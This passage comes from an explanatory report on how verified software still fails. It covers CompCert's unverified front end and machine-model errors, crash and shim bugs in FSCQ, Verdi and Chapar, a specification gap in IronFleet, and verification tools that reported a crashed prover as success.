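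Extending the proofs still exposes ordinary bugs. The team recently finished a functional-correctness proof for a version of the kernel with a more elaborate scheduler on 64-bit RISC-V, and is working on the same proof for 64-bit Arm. Work on these two proofs uncovered several of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0.

### FSCQ and the code around a verified file system

A file system has to survive crashes, so its specification must also define what the disk may contain if the power fails partway through an operation. FSCQ, a file system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a proof in Coq that it recovers correctly after any sequence of crashes and restarts.

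In 2018 Jayashree Mohan and colleagues tested FSCQ with CrashMonkey, a tool that simulates crashes and compares what is on the disk afterwards with what the file system should have saved. They found that FSCQ could lose data after a program had called `fdatasync`, a system call that is supposed to make a file's contents safe before it returns. The cause was an unverified optimisation in the code connecting FSCQ, which runs as a Haskell program, to software written in C. This was a shim fault, because neither the proof nor the specification was wrong, but users still lost the guarantee that the proof was about. A year later, the testing tool Hydra also found a bug in FSCQ.

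### Arm's firmware and the limits of a second tool

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture lets a cloud customer run software in a *Realm*, a protected environment that the rest of the machine cannot inspect. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) manages the Realms, and every customer has to trust it. Arm expects the technology to reach hundreds of millions of devices.

Arm publishes the RMM's C code and a specification that gives preconditions and postconditions for each command. Its engineers have checked the specification and a prototype using interactive proof and model checking, which searches automatically for violations. In a separate project, researchers from Columbia University and Arm used Coq to prove that the C and assembly code of an early prototype refines its own specification.

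Wu and colleagues argued in *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) that a single verification tool might miss some bugs. They checked the firmware with a second tool, ESBMC, a model checker that translates C code into logical formulas and checks them with an automatic solver. They reported that ESBMC could identify "specification failures" within a reasonable time.

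A failure of this kind means the code and its stated conditions disagree, and someone still has to decide which is wrong. The seL4 team faced the same decision during its proofs and often changed the specification.

A second tool protects well against gaps in the first, but much less well against mistakes in the conditions if both tools check the same ones. If, hypothetically, the postcondition for deleting a Realm did not require the firmware to wipe the Realm's memory, both tools would accept firmware that left a customer's data behind for the next user.

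## The CompCert compiler: random testing and an audit of what it trusts

In 2009 the seL4 proof still assumed that the C compiler was correct. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and if it makes an error, called a *miscompilation*, the program that runs is not the verified one. CompCert is a C compiler with its own correctness proof, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria wrote in Coq. According to CompCert's project page, the first public release came out in March 2008. In March 2026 AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, qualified it for a computer aboard ATR 42 and 72 airliners. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler.

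### What the theorem covers

Let $S$ be a source program and $C$ the assembly code that the compiler produces from it. For source programs without undefined behaviour, the theorem in CompCert's manual amounts to this:

$$\mathrm{compile}(S) = C \;\wedge\; S \text{ has no undefined behaviour} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Behaviours}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Behaviours}(S).$$

In words, if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the source program does. *Undefined behaviour* is the C standard's term for operations, such as reading past the end of an array, after which the program may do anything. "Behaviour" here means the program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked volatile, and whether and how it stops, but not its running time or memory use.

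The theorem lets people carry a proof about source code over to the compiled program. If everything $S$ can do is acceptable, so is everything $C$ can do. This works only if the source-code proof and CompCert's proof use the same semantics for the C language. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who preferred to check the output of an ordinary compiler. His reason was that the seL4 proofs use a different logic from CompCert's and might rest on different assumptions about the C language.

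The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. The specification is deliberately incomplete, because failing to compile a program is less dangerous than silently producing wrong code.

The proof covers only part of the route from source text to running program.

| Phase | What happens | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts header files and expands macros | Nothing; this step has no mathematical specification |
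| Front end | CompCert parses the text, works out the types (*elaboration*) and simplifies some constructs | The parser and a final type check, but not elaboration or the simplifications |
| Compilation proper | Fifteen passes take the program through eight intermediate languages to *Asm*, a data structure that describes assembly code | Every pass, including all the optimisations |
| Output | CompCert expands some Asm instructions and prints the result as text, from which an external assembler and linker build the program | Nothing, though AbsInt sells a tool that checks the finished program on some processors |

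The proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, by the manual's estimate. The unverified front-end and output code are shims. The theorem also depends on two sets of handwritten Coq definitions. One defines what C programs mean, based on the C standard, and the other defines what each assembly instruction does, based on the processor manuals. If either set contains an error, the theorem holds for a language or processor that differs from the real one.

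### Testing with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven C compilers, including CompCert, with programs that their tool Csmith wrote at random. The method has four steps:

1. Csmith invents some data types and starts writing a function. At each point it picks at random from the constructs that C allows there, such as a loop, an assignment or a call to another function.
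2. It analyses each new piece of code and discards it if it might cause undefined behaviour, for instance by using a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. Where this analysis is not enough, Csmith adds checks that run with the program, for example around arithmetic that could overflow.
3. The finished program computes a checksum of its global variables and prints it.
4. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, it is probably wrong.

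The second step accounts for most of Csmith's complexity. Compilers may legitimately produce different results for a program with undefined behaviour, so different checksums would not prove that a compiler has a bug. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 points that it leaves to each compiler.

Because the fourth step uses a vote, the testers don't need to work out the right answer in advance. The vote would not reveal an error that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

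Over three years they reported 325 bugs to the eleven development teams. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

In CompCert they found six wrong-code errors in the unverified front end. One of them affected a function that takes an unsigned number `x` and returns the value of this comparison:

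`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The right answer is 1 (true), whatever `x` is. The logical "and" operator, `&&`, yields 0 or 1, and C gives that result a signed type even though `x` is unsigned. The comparison is therefore signed, and −1 is less than both 0 and 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that answer, because it converts −1 to 4,294,967,295, the largest unsigned 32-bit number.

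The proof could not rule out this error because the theorem takes the front end's output as its starting point. Partly in response to these reports, Leroy extended the verified part of the compiler to include C's implicit conversions between number types.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve stack space for a function, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The 16-bit field for that number cannot hold anything below −32,768. The model was an incomplete specification because it put no limit on the field's width, so it accepted instructions that cannot exist on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler would reject such numbers, and it did, so no wrong code reached a user.

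The developers kept this arrangement. In a comment in the current PowerPC model, CompCert's *Module Asm*, they write that "we do not attempt to capture these restrictions" and that the assembler will report an error. Monniaux and Boulmé found that the same kind of mistake had since occurred in CompCert's version for 64-bit Arm processors, where the assembler again caught it. They warned that some wrong values might fit the field, and that the assembler would then accept them.

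After the early fixes, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert then under development. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. They had found errors in the optimising passes of every compiler except CompCert.

Csmith mainly targets optimising passes, where CompCert's proofs are also most complete. The clean result is therefore strong evidence that the proofs worked, but much weaker evidence that everything outside them is correct. In 2011 Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic or dynamic memory allocation, and CompCert did not yet support RISC-V or 64-bit Arm processors. Several faults found later involve one of these features or processors.

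Testing can also check the definitions that the theorem relies on. In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, Campbell turned CompCert's definition of C into a form that can run test programs, and found errors in both the definition and the compiler. In *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr, who helped write Csmith, argued that proofs about real-world code are easier to trust when there is an independent way to check that the code works. A CompCert developer replied that Csmith had helped validate the formal definition of C and find cases that the compiler failed to handle.

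### Faults in the last step before machine code

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that CompCert's proof takes on trust, from Coq itself to the conventions for calling code built with other compilers. They covered the official releases and two extended versions, including CompCert-KVX, which adds support for Kalray's KVX processors. Most of the bugs they describe were in the output-phase code that expands and prints assembly instructions.

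The printing code has a long list with an entry for each instruction. If an entry produces invalid output, the assembler rejects it and compilation fails. The dangerous entries produce a valid instruction other than the intended one. CompCert printed some *fused multiply-add* instructions, which compute $a \times b + c$ in one step, with their operands in the wrong order. For example, swapping $b$ and $c$ for the inputs 2, 3 and 4 gives 11 instead of 10. The bug survived because CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name, which is rare. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and", its exact opposite, and randomly generated programs exposed the mistake.

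The expansion code translates *pseudo-instructions*, single steps in Asm that stand for several real instructions. One example is copying a block of memory, which programmers can request directly and the compiler also does to copy data structures. The right expansion depends on the block's size, its alignment in memory, and which registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) hold the two addresses. Some registers also serve as scratch space during the copy, so the expansion code has to check for overlaps.

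On four architectures (32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V), that check was wrong. Affected programs compiled, assembled and linked without errors but contained incorrect code. According to the project's changelog, CompCert (2025), the fault occurred only in cases involving stack addresses and was fixed in version 3.10 (November 2021). This was a shim fault, but to a user it was the kind of failure a verified compiler is supposed to prevent.

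The audit also found errors in how CompCert handled C. In one test program, a single line declared an array `t` with four elements and then a second array as large as `t`. The program also had a global array `t` with three elements. The C standard requires the second array to have size 4, but CompCert used the global `t` and made it 3.

CompCert trusts a false assumption that memory is infinite and that `malloc`, the function C programs call to request memory, always succeeds. On a real machine, `malloc` returns a null pointer if no memory is left, so careful programmers check for one after each call. Under CompCert's model, that check never finds a null pointer, so somebody could add an optimisation that deletes it and prove the optimisation correct. If the machine then ran out of memory, the compiled program would continue with a null pointer. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation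 in CompCert that exploits the assumption. A research version called CompCertS removes it, but this required a large extension to the compiler.

### Registers missing from the list

The clearest dormant specification bugs in the audit concern registers that pseudo-instructions overwrite. For each pseudo-instruction, the processor model includes a list $L$ of the registers that it may overwrite. The model then guarantees that every other register keeps its value. If $s$ is the state before the operation and $s'$ the state after it, then

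$$\forall r \notin L:\quad s'(r) = s(r).$$

The list is in a Coq file, while the code that expands the operation into real instructions is in a separate OCaml file. Nothing checks that the two agree, so whoever changes one has to remember to change the other. Monniaux and Boulmé describe several cases on 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors where the expansion overwrote a register that was missing from the list.

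As far as they could tell, none of these errors could make CompCert produce wrong code, because the compiler never kept lasting data in the affected registers. But a developer could have changed the compiler, proved the change correct and still caused miscompilations.

Their example is the *leaf-function optimisation*, which some other compilers use. When one function calls another on RISC-V, the processor puts the return address, where execution will continue after the call, in register X1. A function normally saves this address on the stack when it starts and restores it before it returns, because any further call would overwrite X1. A leaf function makes no further calls, so saving the address looks unnecessary, and the optimisation skips it.

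According to the changelog, some of CompCert's built-in operations on RISC-V overwrite X1, and the model did not reflect this until version 3.10. Suppose a developer had added the optimisation before then, and a leaf function used one of these operations.

| Step | X1 in the model | X1 on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Another function calls the leaf function | Holds the return address | Holds the return address |
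| The leaf function runs the built-in operation | Still holds the return address, because X1 is not in $L$ | Holds leftover scratch data |
| The leaf function jumps to the address in X1 | Returns to its caller | Jumps to a meaningless address |

To prove the optimisation correct, the developer would have to show that X1 still holds the return address at the end. It does in the model, so Coq would accept the proof, but the compiled program would probably crash or do something worse.

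CompCert uses a partial form of this optimisation only on PowerPC. Users on RISC-V and 64-bit Arm were safe only because nobody had extended it to those architectures.

In CompCert, the error was in the model of the machine, which assumed more than is true of the real machine. Like the faulty specifications of sorting routines and prime tests, which required too little of the program, this error lets a proof succeed that ought to fail. But the absurd program test, which looks for useless programs that satisfy the specification, is a poor way to find errors in a machine model. Finding them requires comparing the model with what the processor and the expansion code actually do.

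Monniaux and Boulmé proposed splitting each complicated pseudo-instruction into several simple ones, each with a fixed expansion and a fixed list of registers. Verified code would then choose between them. People would still have to write the lists by hand, but each list would describe one short sequence of instructions and be much easier to test.

### Other errors in the models

Like the register lists, CompCert's model of a special load instruction on KVX processors contained a dormant error. The instruction returns 0 instead of crashing when a program reads from an invalid address. The model in CompCert-KVX reproduced this rule from the processor's documentation, but CompCert's definition of "invalid" differs from the processor's. In CompCert's model, an address just past the end of an array is invalid. On the processor, an address is invalid only if it lies outside every page of memory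 that the program may use, and memory just past an array is usually inside such a page. The model therefore specified a result of 0 where the real instruction would return whatever was stored there. The developers corrected the model to leave the result unspecified.

A similar problem affects *bit fields*, which pack several small values into one machine word. To write one field, the compiled program changes some bits of the word and keeps the rest. If the word had no initial value, CompCert's definition of C treated the whole word as undefined after the write, even the bits just set. Monniaux and Boulmé thought somebody might be able to prove the correctness of an optimisation that replaced such a word with an arbitrary value, but they knew of no existing pass that did so.

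*A more precise, more correct stack and register model for CompCert* describes two more errors, which Barany found while planning a version for Kalray's processors. These processors combine pairs of 32-bit registers to hold 64-bit values. One of CompCert's lemmas stated that a program can write any value into any register and read the same value back. This is false for a 64-bit value in a 32-bit register, yet the lemma had been in the source code, essentially unchanged, since 2006. Coq had accepted it because the model's registers had no size limit. The other error was in the rule for reassembling a value from its bytes, which could produce a full 64-bit value from a single byte.

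The developers have found such errors themselves. CompCert's release notes for version 3.5 (February 2019) list two mistakes in its processor models. In both cases, the generated code was right but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

These errors came to light when someone ported the compiler, audited it or revised its models, not through ordinary use.

### How much the audit's conclusion can bear

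Monniaux and Boulmé concluded that none of the problems were in the verified parts of CompCert. They credited the proofs with keeping the number of bugs in its releases many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The record supports this, but part of the conclusion depends on what they counted as verified. The wrong register lists and Barany's false lemma were in the Coq files, alongside the proofs. They count as outside the verified parts only because a definition of the processor is part of the specification.

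Monniaux and Boulmé also argued in their audit that researchers may be worrying about the wrong parts of the trusted computing base. A tool called the *extractor* translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, which then calls some hand-written OCaml routines that the proofs treat as black boxes. Academic researchers work hard to remove the need to trust the extractor and the connections to these routines, but the audit found no CompCert bug that came from either. The bugs had mundane causes: tedious printing code, too many special cases, and two files that had become inconsistent. Monniaux and Boulmé thought the priority should be to check CompCert's models of assembly code and calling conventions against real platforms, and they recommended systematically testing every case in the output code.

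Such checking is possible for Arm's 64-bit architecture, because researchers have written a formal model of it and tested that model against Arm's own validation suite. But CompCert cannot use that model directly, because CompCert's model is more abstract and represents memory as a set of separate blocks instead of one long row of bytes.

Monniaux and Boulmé were not very worried about Coq's proof checker either. They cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but they thought a developer was very unlikely to hit one by accident without noticing. As with the Lean bugs of 2026, this is reassuring only if whoever writes the proof is honest. Monniaux and Boulmé also warned against drawing general conclusions from one project.

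Their count also depends on where people had looked for bugs, because many of their examples come from fixes in the project's history. A part of the compiler that nobody tested would appear to have no bugs. This is a bigger problem for rarely used instructions than for the extractor, since every run of CompCert uses the extractor's output. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023), a short paper about developing extensions to CompCert, also concludes that formally verified software may still need extensive testing.

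### Bugs reported since 2022

CompCert's changelog and its notes for version 3.17 list 29 bug fixes in the seven releases from June 2022 to February 2026. Some concern only warnings, debugging information or installation, and none describes a faulty proof. The table shows some of the fixes that affected the compiler's models or its translation of programs.

| Version | Fault | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
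| 3.11 (June 2022) | The RISC-V model was wrong about converting between 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers when the input is "not a number" | Processor model |
| 3.13 (July 2023) | Whether a bit field could hold negative numbers depended on how the programmer had named its type | Front end |
| 3.14 (May 2024) | On Windows, CompCert used the wrong subtraction instruction when reserving stack space | Output |
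| 3.15 (December 2024) | Parameter names had the wrong scope in some functions that return a pointer to another function | Front end |
| 3.17 (February 2026) | In `switch` statements, CompCert did not convert the listed values to the type of the value being tested | Front end |
| 3.17 (February 2026) | On 64-bit Arm, accesses to volatile variables sometimes used a form of address that the processor does not support | Back end |

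In both the `switch` fault and the error that Csmith exposed in the comparison with −1, the compiler mishandled one of C's implicit conversions between number types. Leroy had moved many of these conversions into the compiler's verified part after the 2011 tests, but elaboration is still unverified, and the 2026 `switch` fault was there.

Version 3.13 also contains a fix that is harder to classify. When a function ends by calling another function, CompCert can free the first function's stack space before the call, since nothing should need it again. But a function that accepts a varying number of arguments keeps track of them in a small structure, which could be freed along with the stack space. CompCert now turns the optimisation off for such functions.

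The project page describes the release as fixing minor issues in the unverified front end. But according to the manual, every optimisation in CompCert has a proof, and this one could still break a correct program. Most likely, the model used in the proof did not include where the structure is stored. If so, the bug is a real counterpart to Monniaux and Boulmé's leaf-function scenario, since the optimisation was correct in the model but wrong on the machine.

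## Verified distributed systems: sixteen bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

Unlike CompCert, which runs on a single machine, a distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages over a network. Any machine can crash at any moment, and the network can lose, repeat or reorder messages. As Wilcox, Woos and colleagues noted in *Verdi* (2015), such systems often behave in ways too complex to test exhaustively, which makes a proof covering every case especially attractive.

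Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in shims, two in specifications and three in verification tools. They also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, and found none.

### What the three systems promise

Many services survive a machine failure because several servers, called *replicas*, each hold a full copy of the data. The replicas must carry out the same requests in the same order, or their copies will diverge. To agree on the order, IronFleet's replicas use MultiPaxos and Verdi's use Raft. Both are *consensus protocols* in which the replicas choose a leader that proposes the next request.

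Both systems aim to provide *linearizability*. A linearizable system appears to its clients (the programs that send it requests) as a single server that handles requests one at a time, in an order consistent with real time.

Chapar is a key-value store, a database that stores each value under a name, called a key. It offers a weaker guarantee, *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who sees an event can also see what led to it. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts an announcement, Bob can see the photo whenever he can see the announcement.

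| System | Developed at | Protocol | Size | What the team set out to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Microsoft Research | MultiPaxos | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# | Clients never see inconsistent results, and the system eventually answers them |
| Verdi | University of Washington | Raft | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | Clients never see inconsistent results |
| Chapar | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Two published algorithms for causal consistency | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | The servers preserve causal consistency; a model checker also checks client programs |

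All three are research prototypes. Xi Wang, one of Verdi's developers, was also an author of the study, which found more bugs in Verdi than in the other two systems.

### The search and its results

Fonseca and colleagues read each system's code, specification and documentation, noted what the verified code assumed about its surroundings, and tried to make those assumptions fail. Their *fuzzer*, a tool that disturbs a running program, repeated and reordered network packets, cut off disk writes halfway, and made operating system calls return errors. A real operating system or network may do any of these. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs known from unverified systems.

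The study covered the servers, the specifications and the tools around the verifiers. It left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the verifiers' core, so it provides no evidence that those parts are sound.

The last column of this table shows whether PK, a test toolkit that the researchers built during the study, detects the bug.

| Where | System | Fault | Consequence | PK detects it |
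|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | Verdi | Treated a partly received request as complete | Server crashes | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Did not mark spaces and line breaks inside a client's data as data | Clients can slip in extra commands | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Assumed that a crash never cuts off a log entry | Server crashes whenever it tries to recover | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Deleted the old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk | A crash at the wrong moment loses data | Yes |
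| Shim | Verdi | Took any failure to open the snapshot file to mean that there was none | Server silently forgets earlier operations | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Used too small a buffer for incoming packets | A server about 200 requests behind crashes | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Assumed that packets can be any size | Leader stops answering clients if another server is about 2,500 requests behind | Yes |
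| Shim | Verdi | Ran out of stack memory | Leader crashes if another server is more than 500,000 requests behind | No |
| Shim | Chapar | Applied duplicated packets again | Clients see an effect without its cause | Yes |
| Shim | Chapar | Never re-sent lost packets | Some clients never see an update, or later ones that depend on it | Yes |
| Shim | Chapar | Left part of an oversized message in a buffer | Servers store data that no client sent | Yes |
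| Specification | IronFleet | Did not require the system to execute each request only once | A faulty version would pass verification | Yes |
| Specification | Chapar | Contained a check that could not fail | A violation would go unnoticed | No |
| Tool | IronFleet | Build tool took a crashed prover for success | Any program passes | Yes |
| Tool | IronFleet | Verifier reported success after a user interrupted it | Unchecked files appear verified | No |
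| Tool | IronFleet | Package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries | Prover cannot run | Yes |

The study's section on verification tools speaks of four bugs, but it describes only these three, and the full table also lists three.

### A repeated packet in Chapar

Chapar's servers send each other new values over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder packets. Each update includes a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies the update only after it has applied all of those.

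In one of the study's test cases, client A stores "NA" under the name `key` and then replaces it with "Request". Client B, on a different server, reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`. Client C uses a third server, which receives these updates in packets, and the network delivers the first packet twice.

| Packet reaching C's server | Value of `key` | Value of `key-effect` |
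|---|---|---|
| A's first update | NA | none |
| A's second update | Request | none |
| B's update | Request | Reply |
| A's first update again | NA | Reply |

The repeated packet passes the server's check because everything it depends on has already arrived, so the server applies it and overwrites the newer value. Client C then reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be. C sees the effect without its cause, which violates causal consistency.

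The algorithm that Chapar implements and the proof both assume a reliable network, but the shim used UDP, which is unreliable. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the communication properties stated in their model hold. They suggested several repairs, including not using UDP and limiting the size of inputs. They were right about the theorem, but the servers that people could download and run did not meet its conditions.

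The same choice of UDP caused another Chapar bug. If a single packet carrying an update was lost, clients of the receiving server never saw that update. They could also miss later updates, because the server held back any that depended on the missing one.

The third Chapar bug came from an OCaml library function that prepares messages for sending. When a message was too large for a UDP packet, sending failed, but the library kept the beginning of the message in its buffer. The next message could join onto this fragment and form a correctly formatted packet with the wrong contents, which other servers accepted and stored. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem and began discussing fixes.

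### What the other shim bugs had in common

Verdi's clients and servers used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, without marking the ones that were part of a client's data. In the study's example, a client's request for the value of `key1` also contains a line break and a second command, asking for `key2`. The server carries out both commands and sends two answers. The client reads one answer per request and cannot match answers to requests, so every later answer arrives one request late. When the client next asks for `key1`, it gets the value of `key2`.

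Three bugs were in the code that saves Verdi's data to disk and restores it after a crash. After every 1,000 events, the server saved a complete snapshot so that it could shorten its log. It discarded the previous snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Of the three systems, only Verdi saved data to disk, and its recovery code was unverified.

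Three more bugs appeared when a server that had been offline asked the leader for everything it had missed. The leader sent the missing entries in one packet, which overflowed the receiver's buffer and, with more entries, exceeded the UDP size limit. After fixing both problems, Fonseca and colleagues found that the leader ran out of stack memory while collecting the entries. A recovering server could crash one leader after another this way and bring down the whole system.

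The stack overflow does not fit well in the "shim" category. The function that failed was OCaml code generated from verified Coq code, and the proof about it was valid. Coq's model puts no limit on stack memory, much as CompCert's puts no limit on memory in general. By the definitions used for the earlier systems, this is a false trusted assumption. Fonseca and colleagues said that this bug was in the "shim layer runtime" and that the oversized-message bug was in a library. Excluding these two leaves nine bugs in the projects' own unverified code.

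Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were not meant to show that servers keep responding, so that property would have remained unproved even with a perfect shim.

IronFleet had no shim bugs and the least unverified code. For example, its developers limited the size of the application's data so that they could prove that every message fits into a UDP packet, which rules out the size errors that stopped Verdi's servers. The result suggests that extending the proof to cover more of the system prevents shim bugs, but IronFleet also had fewer opportunities for them because it did not save data to disk.

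### A seven-line change that still verified

Suppose a client asks a service to add 1 to a counter and gets no answer. Either the request or the answer may have been lost, and the client cannot tell which, so it sends the request again. If the service carries out both requests, the counter goes up by 2.

To prevent this, replicated systems usually give each client's requests sequence numbers and use them to recognise repeats. IronFleet's code provided *exactly-once execution*, the guarantee that a request takes effect once, however often it arrives.

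Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered program still passed the verifier. IronFleet's specification requires the replicas to behave like a single server that runs the application's requests in sequence, and a server that runs the same request twice meets that requirement. The specification was incomplete, but the bug was dormant because the released code removed duplicates.

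They also confirmed the gap without touching the code. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example counter and proved that, under the combined specification, the counter may have reached any value after a client asks for one operation.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution, and said they had known this. They did not consider this a bug, because they do not take linearizability to include exactly-once execution, and because the application running on IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code stating what the specification leaves out.

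Fonseca and colleagues stood by their classification because applications generally expect this guarantee from such a library. They relied on *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, in which Lee, Park and colleagues presented exactly-once execution as a way to turn non-linearizable operations into linearizable ones. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes, instead classifies the case as "specification ambiguity", but adds that a version without duplicate removal would probably be wrong in the sense of being unexpected.

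If the developers meant to allow duplicates, the specification matched their intent. But someone who read "linearizable" in the other sense would have seen the released code behave as expected and had no reason to look further. Fonseca and colleagues admitted that the gap was not obvious to them at first.

In the slides for their talk, Fonseca and colleagues suggested either adding the guarantee to the specification and proving it, or taking duplicate removal out of the code. Taking it out would stop people from relying on a guarantee that the specification didn't make. The developers' comment in the source code serves the same purpose, but only for people who read it.

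### A check that could not fail

The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example client programs. In this program, one client stores a photo and then a post that says "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", fetches the photo. The program should then have reported a fault if the photo was missing, but it reported one if the post was empty.

The check is in a branch that runs only if the post reads "Uploaded", so the post cannot be empty there. This makes it a *vacuous check*, one that passes whatever the rest of the code does. No other assertion in the program tested for causal consistency.

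The first page of the paper that introduced Chapar, which Fonseca and colleagues reproduced in their slides, gives the correct condition for the same example, that if the post is there, the photo must be too. So the developers knew what they wanted to check but used the wrong variable in the code, and reading the paper would never have revealed the mistake. They agreed to make the one-word correction.

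### A crashed prover reported as success

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, sends each source file to Dafny, which calls a lower-level verifier, Boogie, which in turn calls the automatic solver Z3. On the researchers' machine, these pieces failed in sequence:

1. Z3 crashed at once, because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit copy of the solver with 32-bit libraries.
2. Dafny printed its usual summary line, giving the number of errors found. That number counted only errors that Z3 had found in the program, and a solver that never ran had found none.
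3. Dafny then printed another message, stating that the prover had died.
4. NuBuild searched the output for the summary line first, saw no errors and stopped reading.
5. NuBuild reported that the file had passed, and built the program.

Any program would have passed, including one that asserted `false`. There was no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. NuBuild can also spread the work over many remote machines. If one of them briefly ran out of memory, a large build might skip the proof of one file in that run and still pass.

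The developers accepted the researchers' fix, which made NuBuild look for the crash message before the summary. They also replaced the mismatched libraries.

A similar bug affected Dafny on Linux and macOS. If a user interrupted verification from the keyboard, Dafny reported that the files had verified, because Boogie did not handle the kind of error that an interruption causes. No program was built in this case. Boogie's developers fixed this bug as well.

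Both faults are ordinary errors in handling failures, outside the part of a verifier that reasons about proofs. Like the libcrux build that skipped a module's proof, they lead people to believe that a proof exists when nobody has checked one. Fonseca and colleagues recommended designing verification tools so that anything unexpected counts as a failed proof.

### The test toolkit

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests the boundary between verified and unverified code and leaves the verified code alone.

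To test the shim, the researchers wrote three small programs that connect to Verdi's shim in place of the verified server. Together they check that messages arrive intact, both among servers and between clients and servers, and that the log is correct after recovery. Meanwhile, the fuzzer disturbs the network and the disk, and time limits catch servers that hang. This approach finds every shim bug except the stack overflow.

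To test a specification, PK deliberately breaks the code and checks whether it still verifies. It changes part of a condition, blocks an update to the data, or comments out a whole statement. This resembles Gerhart and Yelowitz's search for absurd programs, except that PK starts from the real program and automates the search.

A developer still has to tell PK which functions to damage. In three IronFleet functions, PK needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate removal and still pass verification. PK picks changes at random, and IronFleet describes its protocol and its implementation separately, so a change to one passes verification only with a matching change to the other.

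PK tests verifiers by running simple checks that should fail and confirming that the tools reject them. This catches the NuBuild bug and the mismatched libraries, but PK misses the interrupted verification and Chapar's vacuous check.

The researchers built PK after studying these 16 bugs, so the 13 it found can't be used to estimate how well it would do on another system. The results do show that modest tests can find most of the faults that the proofs did not cover.

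### How the bugs compare with those in unverified systems

To see which bugs verification might prevent, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled known bugs from the unverified systems LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They used confirmed reports from the year to March 2016, leaving out minor bugs and those that did not affect correct functioning. The sample contained 555 bugs, though the categories in their table add up to 549.

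| Part of the system | Reported bugs |
|---|---|
| Storage on a single machine | 230 |
| Management tools | 160 |
| Client libraries | 42 |
| Adding and removing servers | 32 |
| Several threads running at once | 24 |
| Logs and snapshots | 21 |
| Communication | 17 |
| Protocol | 12 |
| Recovery | 8 |
| Configuration | 3 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, while each of the four unverified systems had at least one. They took this as evidence that the proofs prevent a kind of mistake that developers still make after decades of research on these protocols.

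The researchers rejected a direct comparison between these 16 bugs and the 555 in unverified systems. The unverified systems are mature products with large teams, many users and far more features. Users and developers had also reported the bugs in those systems, whereas the researchers searched for the bugs in the verified ones. MIT's course notes add that the unverified systems probably have shim bugs too.

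In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that even the comparison of protocol bugs was with the wrong systems. Jones wanted a comparison with systems checked by other techniques, to learn which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study cannot show this, because it measured what remained after a large proof effort, not what the same effort would have achieved in testing.

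Protocol bugs were about 2% of the reported bugs in the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Most of the features in which those bugs occurred did not exist in any of the three verified systems. Verifying a protocol removes a small number of bugs that are very hard to find by other means, but a product built around it would still need the missing features.

Fonseca and colleagues urged care in generalizing from three prototypes and 16 bugs. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere in the trusted computing base. They may also have missed bugs in the verified code. On whether there could have been any, MIT's notes say "Maybe, we just don't know".

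### Matching a specification to running code at Microsoft

Most companies that use formal specifications for distributed systems write the specification in a language such as TLA+, use a model checker to explore what the specified system could do, and write the code separately, without proving anything about the code. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs the Azure Confidential Ledger service, shows how far the specification and code can then diverge.

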